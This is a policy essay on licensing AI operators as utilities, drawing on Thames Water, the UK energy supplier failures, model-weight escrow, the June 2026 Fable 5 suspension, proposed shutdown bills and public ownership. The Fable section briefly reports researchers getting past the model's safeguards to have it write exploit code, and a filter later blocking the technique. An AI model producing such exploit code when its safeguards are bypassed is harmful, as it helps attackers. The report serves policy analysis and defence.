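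LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* reports that the creditors made another final offer on 1 December. They would invest £3.5 billion in shares, provide more than £6.5 billion in new loans and write off £6.4 billion, or 40%, of the debt owed to them. The government would get a "golden share", with a veto over major asset sales and foreign takeovers. The creditors had improved their offer while ministers were openly considering public ownership, which suggests that a credible alternative helps a government even if it never uses it.

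Fines have been less useful. The creditors also offered a £1.47 billion fund to fix the company's problems, on condition that the regulator, Ofwat, temporarily waived certain penalties for poor performance. A company short of cash can pay a fine only with money it needs for repairs or owes to lenders, so the regulator ends up negotiating over its own sanctions.

Ofwat was still reviewing the offer in early December. Lenders had agreed another £2.4 billion to keep Thames running until autumn 2027, according to LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due amid rescue deal*. The company also wanted to delay about £12 billion of repayments from March 2027 to March 2028. Parke's *Thames Water warns High Court it will ‘most likely’ plunge into administration* reports that the company's barrister told the court special administration was the most likely result if the judge refused.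 Creditors were due to vote on 17 December, before a hearing on 13 January 2027.

Thames's customers have kept their water throughout, but an AI operator couldn't leave its finances unsettled for so long. In the 33 months between the investors' refusal and the December offer, the hypothetical operator's $6 billion of chips would have lost $3.3 billion of book value. Its customers and engineers could also leave, taking money and skills it would need to recover.

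### The energy failures of 2021 and 2022

British energy suppliers failed much faster. Wholesale gas prices soared in 2021, and many small suppliers had not bought enough energy in advance. They had promised some households fixed prices, and the regulator's price cap limited what they could charge most of the others. Nearly 30 suppliers collapsed between the summer of 2021 and the middle of 2022.

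Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, moved about 2.4 million households to suppliers of last resort. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, estimated in 2022 that this would cost about £2.7 billion, or roughly £1,100 per household moved. Energy customers across the country paid for it through their bills.

Bulb had about 1.6 million customers, too many for another supplier to take on at short notice while energy cost more than the price cap allowed suppliers to charge. It entered special administration in November 2021 and remains the only energy supplier to have done so. The government provided about £3 billion to keep it trading. Octopus Energy took over the customers in December 2022 and agreed to repay most of the money.

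Households kept their electricity because these suppliers mainly bought energy and sent bills, while other companies generated it and ran the wires. Changing supplier meant little more than changing an account. The closest equivalent in AI is a gateway that resells other companies' models. An AI operator runs the machines that produce the answers, so its failure would be more like losing a power station.

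The suppliers also failed together, because the same price shock hit all of them. AI operators could also fail together if investors lost confidence in the industry or a price cap fell faster than costs. The companies that would have to take on the failed operators' customers might then be in financial trouble too.

### What would someone need to take over an AI service?

| Tool | What it would need for AI | Where it could fail |
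|---|---|---|
| Step-in rights | The current model and software, passwords and access to the data centres | The model's developer or the cloud company may not have signed the contract |
| Special administration | Money to keep trading and staff who agree to stay | Key engineers may leave within weeks |
| Supplier of last resort | Rivals with spare chips, and customer data they can use | A rival's model may give different answers |
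| Ring-fencing | Cash, chips and the right to use the model, all held by the licensed company | A parent company may own the model |

Escrow could help with the first requirement. The operator would leave a copy of the model with a neutral third party, which would release it after an agreed event such as bankruptcy. The copy would have to include everything a new manager would need to run the model, including the weights, the software that runs them, the safety filters and the settings. The operator would have to update the copy with every release, and someone would have to test that it runs on other machines.

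Each copy in escrow is also another target for thieves. The holder could encrypt it and split the key between the regulator and a court, so neither could open it alone. For an open-weight model, the escrow would need to cover only the operator's own software and settings.

American bankruptcy law offers some protection too. If a bankrupt company abandons a software licence it has granted, the customer can generally keep using the software as long as it keeps paying. But the company doesn't have to provide updates, and a model without security fixes may soon be unsafe to run.

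Rivals may not have enough chips to replace a failed operator's output. Suppose the invented operator fails, and each of its four competitors also sells 2,000 trillion tokens a year and could produce 15% more. Together they could replace 1,200 trillion tokens, or 60% of the failed operator's sales. An administrator would have to keep the failed operator's chips running to supply the rest, so the contracts for leased chips, loans and electricity would have to prevent suppliers and lenders from withdrawing as soon as the operator failed.

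The administrator would also need cash immediately. The operator spends $1.8 billion a year running the service, so a three-month reserve would be $450 million. If that money costs the operator 8% a year and earns 4% in the bank, holding it costs $18 million a year, or just under one cent per million tokens. The licence should forbid the owners from borrowing against the reserve or paying it out as dividends. It could also set aside part of the reserve for bonuses to engineers who stay until the new operator takes over.

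Customers also have to be able to move to another company. They can take their documents, instructions and conversation records with them if the operator exports these in a common format. They can't transfer a customised version of one model to a different model, but they can reuse the examples they trained it on. A hospital would still have to test the new model before relying on it. Critical customers could test a second supplier every year so that they don't have to start during a bankruptcy.

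### When the service should stop

All these tools are meant for cases where the public wants the service to continue. A bankrupt operator's model may be as safe as it was before the bankruptcy, so a new manager should keep it running. But if the model itself is dangerous, keeping it running under a new manager would prolong the danger, so the regulator should be able to stop that model and, if possible, leave an older approved one available.

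An operator can also break its licence and go bankrupt at the same time. An operator running out of money may cut its safety staff first, and an administrator who needs cash may try to sell the model weights to the highest bidder. The licence should keep its safety conditions in force during a bankruptcy and require the regulator's consent before anyone sells or copies the weights.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is an example of a sudden stop. Anthropic released the model for general use on 9 June 2026. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for cyber defence. On 12 June the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from access, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

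The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which has an interest in defending its product, says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Fable became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

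The effects on users are harder to establish. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued the government over "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada. This is an allegation rather than a measured loss. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its other models stayed available, so many customers could switch models without changing supplier. They had also had only three days to build on Fable. Stopping a model that businesses had used for a year, with no substitute from the same company, would probably do far more damage.

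Users also got back a slightly worse service, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept American customers connected. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, tells companies to consider whether they need such controls. A licence could require an operator to be able to cut off one group of users without disconnecting the rest, but the operator would then have to collect more information about everyone.

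### Who could order a stop, and on what proof?

The June order would have been much harder to impose under the draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October 2026. It would set the thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a federal judge in Washington, rather than any department or official, would decide whether to suspend a model.

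| Rule | Who orders the stop? | What would justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order of June 2026 | The US government | A national security concern, which Anthropic says the letter didn't explain in detail |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk above the harm thresholds, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
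| Options in Anthropic's June framework | An agency or a court | A significant risk of catastrophe, or missing or inadequate reports and evaluations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Department of Homeland Security | A system that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" |

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down risky AI systems. Jayapal's charter framework would go further and let federal inspectors trigger a shutdown directly.

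If Anthropic's account of the Fable jailbreak is right, the jailbreak would have fallen far short of the draft bill's thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the incidents disclosed by leading AI companies, including the attack on Hugging Face, has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the test concerns future harm, so the government could argue that the same model might cause more harm next time.

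The draft bill gives the government fewer grounds to act than Anthropic's own framework does. One option in the framework would let an agency act if a developer skipped a required evaluation or gave the evaluator too little time or access, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Under the draft bill, a company's poor records could make an imminent risk harder to prove.

Outside evaluators would supply much of the proof. They would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that reported a risk could still lose a client, as in the earlier auditing example. The framework suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at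 random in high-stakes cases, which would reduce the problem.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

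The right standard of proof for ordering an operator to stop depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a two-week stop would cost an operator and its customers $700 million and prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. The stop is worth ordering if the chance of disaster in those two weeks is above 1.4%. A judge who required proof that disaster was more likely than not would wait far too long, while an official who acted on a 0.1% chance would impose $700 million in costs to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

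A temporary order could limit both mistakes. Anthropic's proposed framework would let an agency act at once against an imminent catastrophe, with an order that expires after a set period unless a court upholds it. With a 14-day limit, the Fable order would have needed a judge's approval by 26 June. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak by the day of the order. That evidence probably wouldn't have satisfied a court.

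The order should also say what the operator has to do to restart the model. Lau and colleagues report that White House officials first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, a standard that security experts said might be impossible to meet. A licence could instead require the operator to fix the fault that led to the order and let independent testers try to reproduce it.

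## Is licensing better than public ownership or open competition?

A licence lets the government set conditions and stop a dangerous service, but the operator still makes most decisions and keeps the profit. A government could instead own the AI companies, run a public AI service alongside them, or leave them to compete under the laws that cover every business.

| | Licensed private operators | Public ownership | A public service beside private ones | Competition under general law |
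|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The regulator sets conditions and the company decides the rest | The government votes its shares or appoints managers | The government controls only its own service | Courts and agencies act after a breach |
| Cost | Users pay for the service and its supervision | The public shares the profits and the losses | Taxpayers pay to develop the public model | Users pay the market price, and victims bear any harm the company can't pay for |
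| Speed of innovation | Slower if releases need approval | Depends on budgets and on investors' willingness to join in | Private companies keep their speed, and the public service usually follows | Probably the fastest |
| Safety | Checks before release | Less pressure for profit, but the owner has to police itself | Covers only the public model | Penalties after harm |
| Access | The licence can include a duty to serve | The government can choose who pays what | Everyone can have a basic service | Companies choose their customers |

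A government can also combine these arrangements, for example by requiring a company it partly owns to hold a licence.

### Owning half of the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI gets its value from books, art, code and research that the public produced, so the public should share in the wealth. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released in June 2026, would give the federal government half the shares in any company whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. The bill covers data centres, chips and advanced robotics as well as models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations.

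Companies would pay in new shares, not cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, and a seven-member commission would vote those shares and choose directors. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, with no more than four from one party. The directors chosen by the commission could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

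With half the votes, the commission could block decisions but not force them through. Abdul El-Sayed's campaign platform, *First, Do No Harm* (2026), would give the public outright control by having voters or public bodies choose a bare majority of each frontier company's directors. It would also make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up any controlling stakes in frontier AI companies.

Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. That would be $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per American if Congress spent none of it on services. But the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. Congress might have to wait years for the cash or find it elsewhere.

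*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes a "one-time" tax, but the bill also taxes every later issue of shares. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion after the first payment, with half owned by the fund, and needs another $1 billion for chips. If investors buy $1 billion of new shares, the fund gets the same number free. The company is now worth $11 billion, so the fund's half has grown by $500 million at the expense of the existing private owners. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

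Public ownership also gives the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. The New Republic warns that Americans would own a "profitable, but toxic, asset". If the hypothetical operator delayed a better model for a month, the fund would bear half of the $50 million loss. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 2 December Sanders demanded a pause on advanced AI. A pause would probably reduce the value of the fund he wants to create.

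El-Sayed recognises part of this problem. In an interview reprinted by The Manchester Mirror, he asked what would happen if the public owned half the stock but nobody enforced the safety requirements. His platform adds an independent agency that would evaluate models before release, which brings it close to licensing. The platform cites Norway's stake in the oil company Equinor as a precedent. In Norway, a separate agency regulates offshore safety, and an American fund would need the same separation.

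Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) proposes dividing ownership among trusts with different public purposes. That would avoid putting the whole industry under one commission, but someone would still have to choose the purposes and decide how much computing power each trust gets.

### A public service beside private ones

Supporters of public AI want governments to build or fund models that anyone can use. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) suggests several forms, including a national agency like a health service and library-like organisations that help people use different models. It argues that building AI teaches officials things they can't learn by supervising private companies, even under strict utility regulation. That experience would help a licensing authority judge a safety case.

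Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* presents a public option as a counterbalance to company services, not a replacement for them. A public option could guarantee basic access and let customers compare private services with it. If a company raised its prices or imposed unreasonable terms, some customers could switch to it without waiting for a regulator to act.

This works only if the public model is good enough. Vincent and colleagues call irrelevance perhaps the biggest risk. Governments have often spent little on such models. According to Brookings' *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Taiwan's government had invested more than $7 million in its own language model, while OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4.

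Apertus is a working example of a publicly developed model. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre, and its weights, training data and code are all public. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads in its first year. Downloads don't show how many people use a model, but its developers know of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents, including sensitive papers in its migration office. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English, which suits a country with four national languages.

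Apertus does less well on other tasks. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses the model, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, says version 1.5 gives more useful answers but still doesn't stick closely enough to its sources, and it hasn't used Apertus in client projects. The developers avoid data they can't publish or that raises copyright problems, which may account for part of the gap. The project also uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing capacity, leaving less for other research.

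Even a weaker model has value if foreign companies can withdraw theirs. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, says access to foreign AI isn't guaranteed. Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, which reports his comment, gives the suspension of Claude in June as an example. More than ten providers now offer Apertus, including the telecoms company Swisscom, so Switzerland has separated developing a model from serving it. A government could copy this by paying public researchers to develop a model and licensing private companies to run it, so that losing one operator wouldn't mean losing the model.

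### Competition under general law

Opponents of utility regulation expect it to delay new products and discourage investment. A spokesman for Mallory McMorrow, one of El-Sayed's rivals in the Democratic primary, told Bridge Michigan that utility regulation in the state was "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive".

Telecoms provides some evidence that regulation can delay new services. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997), the economist Jerry Hausman estimated that American regulators had delayed voicemail and mobile phones by roughly a decade, and that the delay to mobile phones cost consumers tens of billions of dollars a year. Mobile networks needed radio frequencies, so some government involvement was unavoidable. AI companies don't need them, but a licence that required approval for every release could cause similar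 delays.

In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (2012), the economists Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller studied ten years of data on more than 70 fixed-line phone companies in 20 European countries. They found that rules requiring established companies to share their networks reduced investment both by those companies and by the industry as a whole. A newcomer that can rent a network cheaply has less reason to build one. The finding suggests that forcing AI developers to sell access at a very low price could reduce investment. It applies less to rules that let a developer set its own price but forbid it to charge rivals more than other customers.

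AI companies competing under general law would still have legal duties. Lina Khan, who also backs Jayapal's charter plan, points out that product liability and negligence law already apply to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. A start-up could enter the market without permission, and courts could apply old principles to new products without waiting for a regulator to write a rule.

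However, courts applying general law often act late. Hydraulic mining companies used jets of water to wash away hillsides in search of gold. A court in effect outlawed the practice in 1884, but by then the mining had devastated the Sacramento Valley. The threat of damages is also too weak a deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company owns, as in the earlier insurance example. General law is therefore better suited to billing disputes and faulty products than to rare catastrophes.

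### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

The United States tried to replace monopoly regulation with competition through the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let local phone companies, long-distance companies and cable companies enter one another's markets. The Federal Communications Commission then carried out more than 100 rule-making proceedings and other actions to open those markets.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) sums up the result as "scale won". Many parts of the old AT&T merged back together, and a couple of national companies absorbed most local cable operators. A regulator was therefore still needed after the act, to settle disputes over connection fees and mergers rather than to supervise secure monopolies.

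When long-distance calls became cheap, AT&T looked for better profits in local service, and other companies started selling bundles of phone, television and internet that were inconvenient to leave. According to Brookings, AI developers are making a similar move from models to applications as competition reduces the profit on models. A licence that controlled only the price of model access could regulate the least profitable part of the business while customers became tied to the applications.

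Brookings recommends that an independent agency first guarantee fair access to computing power, models and distribution, and then deal with safety and other harms. It argues that nobody can audit a system without access to it. But a regulator could examine an unreleased model without letting any other company buy it, so safety supervision doesn't have to wait for an open market.

### When companies took over water and electricity

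The best evidence on private operation comes from older utilities. During the 1990s, about 30% of Argentina's municipalities, home to about 60% of its people, turned their water services over to private companies. *Water for Life* (Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, 2005) compares the change in child mortality in these municipalities with the change elsewhere over the same period. This removes the effects of national trends and of any constant differences between places.

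"Water for Life", a 2005 study of water privatization in Argentina, found that private operation reduced child mortality by about 8% on average and by 26% in the poorest municipalities. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, but deaths unrelated to water quality did not, which makes it more likely that water explains the difference. Private operators extended the networks to more homes, and poor households had the most to gain from a connection.

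Municipalities decided for themselves whether to privatise, so some other change could have affected the result, though this is less likely because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. In a 2009 study of Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil, however, the economists George Clarke, Katrina Kosec and Scott Wallsten found that connections increased after private companies took over, but increased about as much in comparable places that kept public operators. The private contract in Buenos Aires was renegotiated, like most Latin American water concessions, and the government ended it in 2006.

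In the World Bank study *Does Private Sector Participation Improve Performance in Electricity and Water Distribution?* (2009), Katharina Gassner, Alexander Popov and Nataliya Pushak compared about 300 utilities that brought in private companies with more than 900 that remained state-run, across 71 developing and transition economies. The figures show the estimated effect of private participation.

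| | Water | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Output sold per worker | Up 18% | Up 32% |
| Staff | Down 22% | Down 24% |
| Service | Daily hours of supply up 41% | Losses in distribution down 11% |
| Other gains | Household connections up 12% | Share of bills collected up 45% |

Job cuts explain much of the rise in productivity. If a company cuts its staff by 22% and sells the same amount, output per worker rises by 28%. The study found no general rise in household prices and little sign that private companies invested more. Governments also chose which utilities to hand over, so even careful matching may miss differences between the groups. A study of the first years after a handover also cannot capture slower problems, such as the debts that built up at Thames Water.

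These results support private operation mainly on cost and basic service. Many of the public utilities in the comparison were short of money, and a well-funded public operator might have done as well. No government runs a leading AI service, so a similar comparison isn't possible for AI. Officials could see whether a house had running water, but the qualities an AI licence would have to reward are much harder to check.

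### Does a licence protect the companies that hold it?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. Suppose a licensing rule keeps out new competitors and lets five operators collect an extra $500 million a year from 100 million customers. Each customer loses $5, which is hardly enough to justify writing to a politician, while each operator gains $100 million and can easily pay lobbyists to defend the rule.

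Stigler's examples included the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. His theory doesn't explain everything, since Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 although most of them opposed it. But the danger it describes is real for AI, because licensing lets officials exclude competitors.

A licence can also unintentionally exclude small companies. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year regardless of company size, they take 0.5% of the invented operator's $4.0 billion revenue but 20% of a start-up's $100 million.

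Large AI companies have often supported rules. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says representative government should decide how to manage the risks of frontier AI. The Los Angeles Times objects that companies want regulation only if they have designed it. It notes that OpenAI's preferred regulator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of a standards institute whose AI consortium includes virtually every AI company. Consortium membership doesn't prove that the companies control the regulator, but a small agency would depend on them for expertise and access, which is a stronger reason for concern.

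The companies may also want weak rules more than high barriers. Altman recently called for a "lighter touch regulatory stance", and the White House accord that he and others signed does not provide for government enforcement. According to Phillips, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in late November that shared safety standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind. A company that already pays for safety has an honest reason to want its rivals to pay too, though a rule requiring this may drive out a smaller competitor. Whether the rule reduces risk enough to justify the cost matters more than the company's motives.

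Size thresholds partly protect small companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies its heavier duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. But a sudden threshold can discourage growth, because a company that crossed it could face the whole $20 million cost at once, or 4% of its revenue. The costs could instead rise gradually. Revenue thresholds suit access and billing rules, but safety rules should depend on what a model can do.

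Open entry deals more directly with Stigler's airline problem. The authority would have to license every applicant that met published conditions, decide by a deadline and explain any refusal, which a court could review. It shouldn't be able to reject a newcomer because the market already has enough operators. An exclusive concession can't protect newcomers this way between tenders, which is another reason to prefer licences where several companies can compete.

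Public representatives can challenge the industry's evidence, which would otherwise be the only evidence regulators see. Many American states fund advocates who represent consumers when utilities ask for higher prices, and an AI authority could give similar advocates access to confidential cost and safety files. Limits on regulators taking industry jobs would also help. Sanders's bill would make former commissioners wait five years before working for the AI companies it covers.

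The alternatives to licensing can also be captured. A government that owned half the industry would have its own financial reason to keep competitors out. Companies can spend money to keep general laws from getting stronger. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's* reports that an AI-funded political group spent millions to keep Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress.

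### Can a national licence hold?

Unlike a water company's customers, AI users may be able to download an alternative to their provider's product. On 1 December Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte per parameter, Ergo needs 550 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so a medium-sized company could run this compressed version. The smaller Apertus model has 8 billion parameters and would need only 4 gigabytes at the same compression, so it would fit on an ordinary laptop.

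Users can also buy from abroad. A government can require foreign companies to hold a licence to sell to its residents, as Britain has done with online gambling since 2014. It can also tell banks and app stores not to deal with unlicensed sellers. These measures would stop most casual customers, though determined ones could disguise their location.

Whether customers avoid a licensed service depends on how much they would save. The lifeline tariff in the earlier example added 13 cents per million tokens. A household that uses a million tokens a month would pay an extra $1.56 a year and probably wouldn't notice. A software company that uses 10 trillion tokens a year would pay an extra $1.3 million, enough to make running its own model attractive. If the biggest customers left, everyone else would have to pay more. General taxation would be a safer way to subsidize poorer users.

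| Duty | Effect of open-weight and foreign supply |
|---|---|
| Accurate bills, reliable service and protection if the operator fails | Survives, because customers have a reason to choose a service that offers it |
| Equal treatment of businesses | Survives, and still matters for businesses that can't easily switch |
| Price control | Less necessary where customers have good alternatives |
| Cheap access paid for by other customers | Weakens as large customers leave |
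| Refusing dangerous requests | Works only while no unlicensed model can do the same thing |
| Testing and securing new models | Survives for developers within the government's reach |

Customers want the duties that protect them, so those duties last longer than duties that protect other people, which are easier to escape. A criminal refused by a licensed operator can switch to an open-weight model once one is capable enough, which may take only months. The delay is still useful if hospitals and banks use it to fix the flaws that the new model can find. After that, the government has to rely on criminal law, stronger defences and controls on large data centres, which are much harder to hide than a model file.

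A country's size also affects what it can demand. Suppose meeting its licence conditions costs the invented operator $20 million a year. Each $2.00 sale leaves $1.50 after the cost of producing the tokens, so the operator needs about $27 million in sales there, or 0.7% of its total revenue, to make staying worthwhile. The United States could impose far higher compliance costs without losing its suppliers, and most of the leading developers are within its jurisdiction. A small country could keep its costs down by accepting another government's safety tests and adding only the conditions that protect its own customers.
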